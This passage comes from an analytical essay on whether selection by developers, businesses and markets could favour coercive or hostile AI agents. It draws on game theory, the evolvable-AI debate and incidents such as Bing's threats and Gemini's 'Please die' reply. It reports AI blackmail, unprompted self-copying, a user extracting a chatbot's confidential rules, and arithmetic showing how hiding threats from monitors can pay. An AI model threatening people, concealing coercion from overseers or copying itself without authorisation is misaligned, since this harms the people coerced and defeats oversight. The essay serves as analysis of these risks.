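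Boudry and Friederich also say that domesticated doesn't mean safe. Fighting dogs are domesticated, and so are AI systems that an armed force selects for lethality. They answer Hendrycks's general claim about selfishness but leave open whether people will select AI agents for coercion.

### Breeders, ecosystems and later selectors

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on evolvable AI in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The Living Library's summary of the paper defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. In breeder scenarios, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, while in ecosystem scenarios selection arises from an open environment without human control.

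One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a digital world in which self-copying programs compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and deception emerged there without anyone selecting for them. The three researchers argue that some recent methods are moving in this direction. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. Boudry replies that this is still a breeding program because people choose the coding benchmarks.

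The researchers object that Boudry and Friederich assume centralized control. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Boudry answers that selection by many people can still be selective breeding. Thousands of people bred dogs without a central plan, and their different tastes produced different breeds. Varied tastes among AI users should likewise make it less likely that all agents become selfish.

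That answer works for traits on which people's wishes differ, but less well for traits that serve a wish most breeders share. A law firm, a grocery chain and a shipping company want agents for different jobs, but all of them want lower costs. If threats reduced costs in each business, all three could separately choose agents that make threats.

Another objection is that selection continues after the developer has finished. Even if the developer selects for docility, platforms may favor agents that hold users' attention or evade filters, and adversaries may favor offensive capability. These later selectors could restore traits the developer had removed. Boudry accepts that this can happen but says the harm would come from people pursuing profit or other goals, as when tobacco companies made cigarettes more addictive, rather than from blind evolution.

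For the narrower question of coercion, this concession matters more than the remaining disagreement, because someone who wants profit or victory could select for coercive agents while approving every copy made. The agents wouldn't need to reproduce on their own or care about their own survival.

Whether later selection would actually undo the developer's work depends on its strength and pace. Suppose each new model release divides the ratio of threatening agents to ordinary agents by *f*. Businesses then choose among configurations *n* times before the next release, and each round multiplies the ratio by *w*. Over the full cycle, the ratio changes by a factor of

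*wⁿ* / *f*

If each release cuts the ratio to one-hundredth of its previous level, *f* is 100. With weekly choices and a new release every 26 weeks, a 10 percent advantage for threatening agents multiplies the ratio by about 12 between releases. This is less than the developer's hundredfold reduction, so threats become rarer with each cycle. A 20 percent advantage multiplies the ratio by about 114, slightly more than the reduction, so threats slowly spread. The break-even advantage is about 19 percent.

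These numbers are hypothetical, and the model assumes that businesses carry their instructions and memory over from one release to the next. It still shows why weak selection that happens every week could outweigh strict but slow selection by developers. Researchers would need to measure both kinds of selection to settle the dispute for a particular market.

### The exchange in July 2026

Boudry condensed these arguments into a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, which PNAS published in July 2026 with a response. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because people can evaluate complex AI only by its "phenotype", or outward behavior, which limits their ability to find rare but catastrophic failures. They add that the trade-off between a system's usefulness and how easily people can control it makes the problem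 worse.

Tests can miss rare failures. If an agent makes threats in a share *p* of negotiations, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When that chance is 5 percent, *p* is approximately 3/*n*. After 3,000 tests without a threat, a developer can therefore rule out only rates above about one in 1,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A million real negotiations at that rate would produce about 1,000 threats. This calculation generously assumes that the tests resemble real negotiations, including the opportunities to profit from a threat.

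Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that breeders have always judged animals by outward traits. For thousands of years they bred dogs without knowing anything about genetics. That is true, and the method worked for the traits breeders observed. Its limitation is clear from the Novosibirsk rats, which were tame toward people but still inclined to kill mice. Judging agents by their behavior can work against coercion only if someone observes how they treat the people they could coerce.

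The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that deception gives AI leverage over people, especially in agents that can act, and cite an *IEEE Spectrum* article about an AI agent that blackmailed a developer. Boudry argues that such systems only appear deceptive, because real deception serves the deceiver's interests. A moth doesn't know that the pattern on its wings is misleading, but the genes for the pattern spread when it fools a predator. Boudry sees no comparable interest in a deployed language model, because its future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. Apparent blackmail, in Boudry's account, comes largely from the model's ability to continue the kind of story it has been placed in.

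A model may well first come to write a threat by imitation. But if a company keeps the instructions and memory that led to the threat because they also led to a cheaper contract, success affects what spreads. The weights may stay the same while the configuration around them is copied. Imitated blackmail can be selected as readily as any other kind, since the owner's profit doesn't depend on what the model intended.

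Boudry cites developers' behavior as evidence that selection currently works against misconduct. They retrain models that behave deceptively, and competition to release new models has also encouraged them to build better tools for alignment, the effort to make AI behave as people intend. This creates selection pressure against coercion that developers discover and want to remove, but not against coercion that only a business's suppliers see.

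Müller and colleagues report that AI systems have copied themselves without an explicit prompt, and have exploited security flaws in host computers to make unauthorized copies. They don't attribute these abilities to evolution, but argue that the abilities could start an ecosystem scenario. Boudry agrees that self-replicating agents should be banned from the wild, and thinks some will probably escape eventually. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with neither side winning permanently.

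### Drexler on parameters and procedures

In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler (2026) questions whether evolution would make AI systems selfish. Drexler argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters (a model's weights), architectures, training procedures and data. Developers keep the ones that perform well on useful tasks. An animal has to survive to reproduce, so every feature of its mind evolved under that requirement. A model doesn't have to keep itself running, because people can store, copy and restart it whenever they want.

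An AI product may also lack a stable self for selection to favor. It can consist of dozens of models that start up for a brief task and then stop. Copies can share what they learn, so knowledge can persist even if no individual copy does. Drexler compares selection among AI systems to breeding domestic animals and expects it to produce systems that respond to requests and lack survival drives of their own.

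The argument weakens the case for expecting agents that threaten people to avoid being shut down, but it does much less to weaken the case for expecting agents that do so to complete a task. Training can preserve a weight change that makes profitable threats more likely even if the agent has no drive for self-preservation, just as it can preserve a change that improves arithmetic. Drexler's description also fits training better than deployment, where a business may keep or discard a whole configuration, including its tools and memory.

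Drexler warns that selecting systems for pleasing people can cause harm, as it did when social media companies optimized their algorithms for engagement, and he doesn't claim that systems selected for usefulness are safe. In a note to the essay, he also lists profit maximization by AI or corporate entities among the conditions that could produce goal-directed or self-preserving behavior. Because such behavior would depend on particular conditions, he thinks developers and governments could address it through training, design and regulation.

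### Control over copying and control over criteria

The evolvable-AI researchers want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under absolute and centralized human control, partly because inherited learning could speed up AI evolution, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where one of them works. Central control would make an ecosystem scenario much less likely. It would not prevent coercion that the people in control rewarded, and it could help a government or company standardize a coercive agent that worked well.

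A company that discovers that its agent threatens suppliers can change how it measures success, delete the configuration and stop making copies. In an ecosystem scenario, where no one controls the selection, agents that evaded deletion would leave more successors. Selection for coercion is therefore easier to reverse when a company controls it, but only if the company knows about the coercion and has a reason to give up its benefits.

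A company or army that selects AI agents for profit or victory also has good reason to remove outbursts, which can reveal plans or hit the wrong target. As with guard dogs, it could make its agents calmer and more obedient while making them more coercive toward outsiders.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't apply the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing how far the whole system around a model can evolve, in addition to the usual checks for bias, deception and dangerous capabilities. A low score would reveal little about coercion by a breeder. To assess that, an inspector would need to know which results decide whether a configuration survives, and whether anyone reads the messages that produced those results.

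## When threats and retaliation pay

Planned threats, outbursts and revenge will each spread in a company that keeps its most profitable agents only if they earn more than they cost. Biologists and economists study this trade-off with simple games, in which a strategy's payoff depends on what the other players do. The games don't depend on genes or feelings, so they also apply to software, provided that people or programs copy strategies with higher payoffs more often.

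### How common fighting becomes

In the Hawk-Dove game, two contestants meet over a prize worth *V*. A Hawk fights until one side is injured. A Dove yields to a Hawk, and two Doves settle the matter harmlessly. The loser of a fight pays a cost *C*, and two Hawks are equally likely to win. Carr (2025), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, gives the average payoffs:

| | Meets a Hawk | Meets a Dove |
|---|---|---|
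| Hawk | (*V* − *C*) / 2 | *V* |
| Dove | 0 | *V* / 2 |

If a share *p* of the population are Hawks, the two types earn on average

Hawk: *p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V*

Dove: (1 − *p*)*V*/2

Rare Hawks meet mostly Doves and earn about twice as much as a Dove does, so they spread. When almost everyone is a Hawk, a Hawk earns about (*V* − *C*)/2. That is less than a Dove's zero if a lost fight costs more than the prize is worth, so Doves spread instead. The mix settles where the two payoffs are equal. Subtracting one from the other leaves *V* − *pC* = 0, so

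*p* = *V* / *C*

With a prize of 2 and an injury of 10, Hawks settle at 20 percent of the population. Two Hawks then meet in 4 percent of encounters, so the expected injury per encounter is 0.04 × 10, or 0.4. If the injury rises to 40, Hawks fall to 5 percent and meet each other in 0.25 percent of encounters. The expected injury falls to 0.1 because each fight is four times as harmful but fights are 16 times rarer.

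Imitation leads to the same mix of Hawks and Doves as breeding. *Introduction to Game Theory*, a set of course notes, describes a simulation that starts with 20 Hawks among 200 players, a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 3. At each step, a random player compares its payoff with another player's and switches to that player's strategy if the other payoff is higher. The share of Hawks rises to about two-thirds, which is the prize divided by the injury cost (*V*/*C*). Companies that copy their competitors' best-earning agents would be following much the same process.

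Mouginot and colleagues use the game to explain why male chimpanzees fight less often than male bonobos but more severely. They suggest that fights within a chimpanzee community are harmful because they weaken the group that defends its territory, in addition to the risk that a rival returns with allies. In the model, the frequency of fights depends on (*V*/*C*)², so if the harm from fighting (*C*) were only 1.7 times as high, fights would fall to about a third, roughly the difference they observed in physical aggression. The prize may also be larger for male bonobos, because a few of them father an especially large share of the young. The researchers had no data on how often bonobos wound each other, though museum specimens show more injuries in chimpanzees.

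For software, *C* measures how much losing a fight lowers an agent's chance of being kept or copied. If a company restarts a defeated agent and carries on as before, *C* is close to zero. When *C* is smaller than *V*, Hawks earn more than Doves in any mix of the two, so they take over.

### The price of a planned threat

A Hawk fights everyone it meets, whereas an agent that plans its threats can choose when to make them. Suppose a threat succeeds with probability *s* and then brings a gain *G*. Someone able to punish the agent detects the threat with probability *d* and imposes a penalty *F*. The threat pays on average if

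*sG* > *dF*

If a purchasing agent's threats succeed 30 percent of the time and save 1,000 when they do, the expected saving is 300 per threat. With a penalty of 5,000 for each detected threat, the agent breaks even at a detection rate of 6 percent. At a detection rate of 20 percent, the expected penalty is 1,000, and the agent loses an average of 700 per threat.

Now suppose the agent can spend 50 on concealment and reduce detection to 2 percent. Its expected penalty falls to 100, and each threat earns 300 − 100 − 50, or 150. The punishment that made open threats a bad bargain has left hidden ones profitable. Changing only the penalty gives this pattern:

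| Penalty | Average result of an open threat | Average result of a concealed threat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +300 | +250 |
| 1,000 | +100 | +230 |
| 5,000 | −700 | +150 |
| 15,000 | −2,700 | −50 |

Hiding threats wastes money when there is no penalty. Once the penalty exceeds about 280, hidden threats earn more than open ones, and they stay profitable until it reaches 12,500. Within that range, selection by profit favors agents that hide their threats over those that threaten openly or don't threaten at all.

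In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare AI control to antibiotics and argue more broadly that any attempt at control that is less than fully effective will select for the ability to get around it. The arithmetic supports a weaker version. Imperfect punishment still reduces coercion whenever it makes even the most profitable form of coercion worse than not coercing. At a penalty of 15,000, detecting 2 percent of concealed threats is enough to make them unprofitable. The punisher can also leave the penalty at 5,000 and either raise the detection of concealed threats from 2 to just over 5 percent or make hiding them cost more than 200.

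A penalty can also reduce coercion for only a while. If most agents that make threats do so openly, a penalty of 5,000 soon removes the open ones, and the number of threats drops. Agents that conceal their threats may be rare at that point, but they earn more than agents that make no threats, so their share grows. A regulator who counted only detected threats would see a steep fall and might miss the later rise, because a hidden threat is a tenth as likely to be detected as an open one.

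A threat is harder to conceal than a theft because the target has to know about it. An agent can hide it only from others, such as its own user, the developer or a regulator. Making it easy and safe for suppliers to report threats is therefore a direct way to raise *d*. To avoid being reported, an agent might choose targets who have something to lose by complaining, or phrase the threat as a friendly reminder. But vague wording can also make a threat less likely to work. If it halved the success rate to 15 percent, the concealed threat in the example would only break even.

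An agent that lashes out with little regard for the consequences doesn't prepare a way to hide it, so penalties make the agent less profitable to keep. Punishment should therefore remove reactive aggression but lead some agents to hide their proactive aggression.

### Why striking back can pay

That prediction treats every outburst as a loss, but a reputation for striking back can prevent attacks that would cost more than the retaliation.

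Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The logic of Animal Conflict*, showed how this could work in a computer simulation of animal contests. Winning earned 60 points, serious injury cost 100, and each dangerous move had a 10 percent chance of injuring the opponent. They ran 2,000 contests for every pairing of five strategies. A Hawk always used dangerous moves. A Mouse never did, and fled from anyone who used them. A Retaliator fought harmlessly unless its opponent escalated, and then hit back. (A Bully, which attacked first but backed down when its opponent kept fighting, did not do well enough to take over.)

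Hawks lost an average of 19.5 points against each other and 18.1 against Retaliators. Two Retaliators earned 29 points each, because neither started a dangerous fight. In a population of almost all Retaliators, no other strategy earned more than Retaliators, though a Mouse earned as much.

The fifth strategy, the Prober-Retaliator, also hit back when attacked but occasionally attacked without provocation. It stopped if the opponent retaliated and continued otherwise. This is close to proactive aggression, since the attack lasts only while it works. Probing was an advantage only against Mice. With the payoffs in the simulation, Prober-Retaliators replaced Retaliators as the main type once Mice made up more than 7 percent of the population. By analogy, agents trained never to resist pressure may act as Mice, giving everyone else's agents a reason to use coercion.

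Maynard Smith and Price also identified changes that would make Hawk the best strategy. One was raising the chance of injury from a single dangerous move to 90 percent, which favors whoever strikes first. Another was making a safe retreat as bad for the animal as a serious injury, as in a species where each male fights only once in his life. A company that deletes any agent after one lost negotiation comes close to creating the second condition, because an agent that backs down is deleted anyway.

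### Honor in German classrooms

In honor cultures, people such as herders, street gang members and prisoners, who often can't rely on police to protect them, try to deter attacks by showing that they will answer even a small insult with violence. *Honor in the Wild* tested whether such deterrence limits violence, using surveys of 26,284 pupils, mostly about 15 years old, in 1,365 school classes in the German state of Lower Saxony. The pupils rated statements such as one calling a man a weakling if he won't use violence to defend himself against insults. Sixteen percent reported that they had hit or kicked another student or extorted money or things in the previous semester.

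Pupils who endorsed honor more strongly were more violent, and so were pupils in classes where such beliefs were more common. But the link between a pupil's own beliefs and violence was weaker in those classes. An increase in a pupil's endorsement of honor from one standard deviation below average to one above raised the predicted chance of violence by 7.9 percentage points in a low-honor class and 5.8 in a high-honor class. The researchers conclude that pupils committed to retaliating deter others from attacking to gain status. They argue that if the violence had been mostly reactive, widespread honor would have strengthened the link, because each fight would have provoked another.

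Even with deterrence, the predicted chance of violence rose from 16 to 27 percent if a pupil and the class both moved from average honor to the highest class average in the data. It would fall back to 16 percent only if honor rose to more than two and a half times that maximum. The survey also found no sign that unequal honor within a class increased violence, although the researchers had expected inequality to give probers easier targets. The survey covered a single point in time, so it can't establish that honor caused the violence or the deterrence. It does suggest that retaliation can reduce the reward for attacking while still leaving a group more violent overall.

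### Anger as a commitment

A threat of revenge can fail to deter cheating because revenge takes time and money and doesn't undo the loss. A cheater who expects the victim to reason this way won't be afraid. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people solve this problem by committing themselves in advance, through what he called "a voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice".

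In *How the Mind Works*, Pinker (1997) describes a buyer who values a car at $20,000 but makes an enforceable $5,000 bet that he will not pay more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the car is worth to him, so a dealer who can profit at $16,000 has good reason to accept that price. Schelling's reasoning also applies to weapons that retaliate automatically, such as the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which fails as a deterrent because its builders kept it secret.

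Several researchers independently proposed that anger works as such a commitment. The economist Jack Hirshleifer did so in a paper, *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*. Another economist, Robert Frank, developed the idea in his book *Passions Within Reason*, which Collins (2012) reviews. On Frank's account, an angry person punishes a cheat even when a calm person might decide it isn't worth the trouble. People who expect this are less likely to cheat.

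A disposition to retaliate can be profitable even though each act of retaliation loses money. Suppose partners cheat an agent in 10 of every 100 deals, and it loses 100 each time, or 1,000 in total. If the agent becomes known for retaliating, which costs it 20 each time, partners cheat it only twice. It then loses 200 to cheating and 40 to retaliation, a total of 240. If nobody knows that the agent retaliates, partners still cheat it 10 times, and its losses rise to 1,200.

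Anger may also explain why calculated threats work. In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) had pairs of people play a game for money. In one version, the first player can share, keeping $7 and leaving $13 for the second, or grab, which changes the offer to $17 and $3. After a grab, the second player can accept the $3 or punish the first player by leaving both with nothing. A second player who cares only about money accepts.

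In the researchers' model, frustration is the gap between what a player expected and the best result still available. A frustrated player gives up money to hurt the person responsible, according to

utility = own money − θ × frustration × other's money

where θ measures how readily the player gets angry. A second player who expected $13 has a frustration of 10 after a grab. Accepting is then worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17, and punishing is worth 0, so the player punishes if θ is above about 0.018. A player who expected a grab feels no frustration and takes the $3. A threat sent beforehand can move the players from one case to the other, because a player who believes the threat has worked now expects the larger share. In the experiment, threats changed what players expected, led to more costly punishment, and deterred first players from grabbing.

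The sender of such a threat may plan it calmly, but others believe the threat because of how they expect the sender to react later. Selection for effective threats in people could therefore have preserved some reactive aggression along with the proactive kind, which makes it harder to predict that the two will simply separate.

Pretending to be angry has fewer drawbacks than being angry, however. Maynard Smith and Price reasoned that if animals avoid reckless fighters, an animal can gain by imitating uncontrollable rage, and others can then gain by challenging the imitators. A sign of rage keeps deterring others only if it is hard to fake. They suggested musth as an example, a periodic state in male elephants in which a dark fluid runs down the face and other elephants keep away. Pinker thinks that human emotions may be tied to blushing, trembling and other involuntary reactions because these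 are hard to fake, but he calls the theory unproven. In *Emotions as Strategic Signals* (2004), the philosophers Ross and Dumouchel reject the game-theoretic model behind Frank's account and ask how much of the account can survive without it.

### Whether software needs anything like anger

An AI agent can write a furious message as easily as a calm one, and the recipient can't look for physical signs of anger, such as a flushed face or shaking hands. Angry wording alone should therefore deter very little.

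Even among people, anger seems to help mainly when a threat would otherwise be hard to believe. *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (2014) reports an experiment in which people decided how much money to offer someone who had sent a written threat. When the threat backed a demand for 70 percent of the money, people offered more if it came with an angry face than with a neutral one. The face made no difference when the demand was for an even split, where the threat was believable anyway.

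A software agent can make a threat believable without anger if others can see the rule it follows and the agent cannot change that rule. For example, a company could announce that its purchasing agent will not order from a supplier for 90 days after that supplier breaks an agreement, and give the agent no power to make exceptions. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea of gaining from an irreversible conditional commitment to a 1956 paper by Schelling.

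In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code before acting. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a simple program called CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise refuses. Two CliqueBots cooperate even if they meet only once, because changing one so that it cheats would make the other refuse. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any possible outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the other could force on it. Those outcomes include very unequal ones, so readable code can support one-sided demands as well as fair cooperation.

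CliqueBot is also brittle, since two equally cooperative programs will refuse to cooperate with each other if their code differs at all. Some later designs simulate the other program to predict what it will do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that simulation can produce cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but can also leave players worse off by making new threats possible. It also reviews research in which language-model agents that could read each other's programs both cooperated with and deceived each other.

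Real companies may not be able to offer this kind of proof. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that others may be unable to inspect all of a program's code, and that the owner may change it after they have looked. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) observes that revealing the code may be impractical. For example, a company would have to show its suppliers the private instructions of the agent that bargains with them.

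Fixed rules can also prevent a deal, as when two agents have each committed to rejecting any share below 60 percent. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies failures of this sort, in which players hold mistaken beliefs about the programs they will face. Anger can also keep people from reaching a deal, but they can calm down and drop their demands, whereas an agent bound by a fixed rule cannot.

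When others can verify an agent's rule for retaliating, a company can deter them by choosing an agent that retaliates, without needing one that loses its temper. This retaliation is proactive, because the company can withdraw the rule if it no longer benefits from it. A written rule can also be narrower than a temper, requiring retaliation for broken agreements but not for a customer's rudeness.

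Where others can't verify a rule, a stubborn disposition trained into the model might provide some of the deterrence that anger does. Suppliers could learn about it from experience, particularly if thousands of copies of the model behaved alike. Deterrence could then favor some reactive aggression, but only reactions that leave exploiters worse off. Few companies want to discourage customers from correcting invoices, so deterrence wouldn't favor insulting those who do.

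### Tit-for-tat and extortion

Retaliation can also be mild and brief. Researchers often study it with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With commonly used payoffs, both players earn 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. In a single round, a player always earns more by defecting, but players who meet repeatedly can reward and punish each other.

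The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited theorists to submit strategies for a computer tournament. The winner, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move, so it retaliates once for each defection and resumes cooperating as soon as the partner does. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* notes that the next winners, including a more forgiving version of tit-for-tat, were also largely cooperative.

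In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson found that the repeated game also allows something less friendly. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that a player who remembers only the previous round can force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the partner does. With the payoffs above, an extortionate strategy enforces

own average − 1 = χ × (partner's average − 1)

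χ is the extortion factor. When χ is 1, the two players earn the same, and *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* identifies that case with tit-for-tat. When χ is 3, the extortioner's gain above the mutual-defection payoff is three times its partner's.

One strategy with a factor of 3 chooses its next move at random, with these probabilities:

| What happened in the last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
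|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13, or about 85% |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26, or about 27% |
| Both defected | 0 |

Against a partner who always cooperates, this strategy cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds on average. It earns about 3.73 per round and the partner about 1.91. The partner earns less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, but defecting all the time would reduce its average to 1. A partner that adjusts its behavior to raise its own payoff therefore ends up cooperating fully, and each gain it makes raises the extortioner's payoff by three times as much.

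Extortioners do badly against each other because each enforces a payoff ratio in its own favor. If each player's surplus over 1 must be three times the other's, both surpluses must be zero, so both players earn 1. An extortioner also earns only 1 against tit-for-tat, which equalizes the players' payoffs, while two tit-for-tat players earn 3 each.

In a whole population, the result resembles the Hawk-Dove game. Suppose the population contains only these extortioners and players who always cooperate, and everyone plays everyone else for a long time. Extortioners earn more than cooperators while they are rare, so they spread. As they become common, they meet each other more often and their advantage shrinks. The two types earn the same when extortioners make up 4/9 of the population. If the cooperators switched to tit-for-tat, the extortioners would lose their advantage entirely.

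People don't always behave like the adaptive partner in the theory, since some will give up money to punish an unfair opponent. But *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* found that, in laboratory games, an extortionate program earned more than a generous one when the game was long enough and participants knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation. Perhaps people see less point in punishing a machine. If so, an agent that discloses it is an AI might be able to extract more from people than a human negotiator could.

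People also extort each other in repeated social dilemmas, as *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* reports. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining* found that extortioners were harder to discipline when the more competitive player received a bonus. Companies that rank their agents against each other could create such a bonus without intending to. *Outlearning extortioners* studies "unbending" strategies, which refuse to give in to extortion. Against these strategies, an extortioner that is trying to earn more does best by offering fairer terms.

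Extortion in this mathematical sense isn't always coercion. It is coercive when mutual defection stands for two companies sabotaging each other, because the extortioner's demand then rests on a threat of harm. If mutual defection just means the companies do no business, the exploited partner still earns 1.91 instead of 1, and the extortioner is only bargaining hard.

An agent could avoid the extortioner's main weakness by cooperating with copies of itself and with firm opponents, and extorting only those that give in. This is mathematically possible, and software can often identify its counterpart more reliably than an animal can. An outsider would have trouble noticing the extortion, because it is defined by exact probabilities that the agent doesn't reveal. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024)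 presents a detection method that could help. An investigator would need records of how the agent treated its weakest partners, since its dealings with the strong ones would look fair.

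## How the market treats hostile outbursts

A customer notices an insult at once and can complain, post a screenshot or switch to a rival product, whereas extortion aimed at weak partners can go unnoticed for a long time. Hostile outbursts are therefore the kind of aggression that commerce is most likely to suppress. The best-known incidents since 2023 mostly fit that expectation, though the pressure came more from bad publicity than from departing customers, and some products attract attention by being provocative.

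### Bing in February 2023

In early February 2023, Microsoft opened a new chatbot in its Bing search engine, built on OpenAI technology, to people on a waiting list. The chatbot soon turned hostile toward some of them. O'Brien's *Is Bing too belligerent?* describes a long conversation with an Associated Press reporter in which it complained about past coverage of its mistakes, denied making them, and threatened to expose the reporter for spreading falsehoods. When asked to explain itself, it compared the reporter to Hitler, mocked the reporter's face and teeth, and claimed to have evidence linking the reporter to a murder in the 1990s.

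Other users drew hostile replies from the chatbot by correcting it or prying into its instructions. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of such exchanges, describes a user who asked when a film released in December 2022 was showing. The chatbot insisted that it was still February 2022, and when the user corrected it, it threatened to end the conversation unless the user apologized. According to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter*, a student, Marvin von Hagen, got the chatbot to reveal what appeared to be its confidential rules. After he publicized them, it warned him that it could "do a lot of things if you provoke me", including exposing his personal information.

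These outbursts were largely reactive. Each followed a challenge, and none shows any sign of preparation. Two included demands, for an apology and for an end to the provocation, so they were also crude attempts at coercion. The threats were empty because a search chatbot had no way to publish anyone's personal details.

Microsoft attributed the hostile replies to sessions of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model, and to the model's tendency to reflect the user's tone, in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing. The AP had received defensive replies after only a handful of questions, so long sessions can't have been the whole cause. Two days after that post, and ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to 5 exchanges per conversation and 50 exchanges per day. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot also began to decline questions it would have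 answered a week earlier, replying "I prefer not to continue this conversation".

A cap on exchanges mainly reduces the opportunity for an outburst. A model that turns hostile in the tenth exchange does not become less aggressive because the conversation stops at the fifth, just as Trut's foxes would not have become tamer if she had spent less time at their cages. Microsoft was also adjusting the model in the same weeks, but the cap was the remedy users noticed.

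Within days of Microsoft limiting the length of Bing AI chats, it reported that many testers wanted longer chats back, and it raised the limits to 6 exchanges per conversation and 60 per day. *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (Huculak, 2023) lists further increases to 10, 15 and finally 20 exchanges per conversation by March 27, which quadrupled the original limit in 38 days. Microsoft also let users choose between "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" tones, so users did part of the selection themselves.

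It is unclear whether customers were demanding a milder chatbot. In the first week, 71 percent of ratings on its answers were positive, and Microsoft noted with approval that people were using the chat for "social entertainment", in a few cases for two hours at a stretch. The pressure to rein it in came from journalists and from early users whose screenshots spread on social media. Those screenshots may have put off people who had not yet tried the chatbot, and the ratings would not reflect that.

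The hostility also predated the launch. The Irish Times' *Microsoft was tuning AI for months to fix disturbing responses* (2023) traces complaints on the company's own online forum back to November 2022, some of them about an older model called Sydney. Fortune (2023) describes a user in India who encountered Sydney, and quotes Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, as saying that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true of a laboratory, but users had already reported them on the forum.

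Microsoft released the chatbot anyway, hurrying to get ahead of Google. Competition rewarded an early release despite a known fault, then made the fault damaging to Microsoft once reporters found it. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told the AP that OpenAI had done a decent job of filtering toxic replies from ChatGPT, and found it bizarre that Microsoft had removed those guardrails. ChatGPT, a calmer product built on similar technology, was already on sale, so the outbursts were avoidable.

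A company can hide an outburst without preventing it. In O'Brien's account, the chatbot produced a toxic answer that vanished within seconds, then offered a fun fact about a cartoon character on a cereal box. A filter probably erased the answer after the model had written it. Such filters reduce the number of insults that customers read, which weakens the company's commercial reason to change the model itself.

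### A reply that nobody provoked

In November 2024 CBS News reported that Google's Gemini chatbot had told a graduate student in Michigan that he was a burden on society and ended its reply with "Please die." The student had been asking it ordinary questions for homework about the problems of aging adults. Google said that the reply violated its policies and that it had taken action to prevent similar ones, but didn't explain what the action was. As with Bing, the company answered within days, in response to the press.

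The published conversation contains no insult, complaint or rejected answer, so the reply fails the first part of the behavioral test, which asks whether the act follows a provocation. The reply also made no demand and could not have gained anything, so it was hostile text that fits neither kind of aggression. Counting it as reactive would broaden that category to include anything unpleasant.

Ordinary customer choice can do little about faults this rare. If one conversation in ten million ends in a hostile outburst, almost no customer will see one, and a rival whose chatbot never has them will win hardly any extra business. Publicity changes that by showing one person's experience to millions. Selection against rare outbursts therefore depends on whether the victim keeps a record and someone is willing to publish it, conditions that a student with a screenshot can easily meet.

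### The negotiation tournament

Incidents show how companies respond to embarrassment, but not whether a hostile agent earns less than a friendly one when its behavior isn't publicized. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test of that question so far, a tournament at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

Participants wrote instructions for a negotiating agent, and the organizers ran every agent on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over a used table. In the final round, 197 agents bargained over a used chair, a rental contract and a job contract. Every agent met every other agent in both roles, for a total of 180,098 negotiations across the two rounds. The organizers judged agents on how much they gained for themselves, how much the two sides gained together, the impression they left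 on the other side, and how few messages they needed.

To measure style, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and, separately, for dominance. Warmth meant friendliness and empathy, while dominance meant being firm or forceful and pressing one's own interests, for instance by opening with an ambitious price. One researcher also rated a fifth of the instructions by hand, and these ratings agreed well with the model's (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect).

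The next table uses their estimates to show how 50 extra points of warmth or dominance affected what an agent gained for itself. A failed negotiation counted as $0 in the two price negotiations and 500 points in the two contracts. "No clear effect" means the estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Negotiation | Average gain | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, deals only |
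|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | $37 | +$6 | −$6 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Used chair | $28 | +$3 | No clear effect | +$3 | +$4 |
| Job contract | 1,634 points | +112 | −33 | No clear effect | +28 |
| Rental contract | 1,900 points | +226 | −90 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

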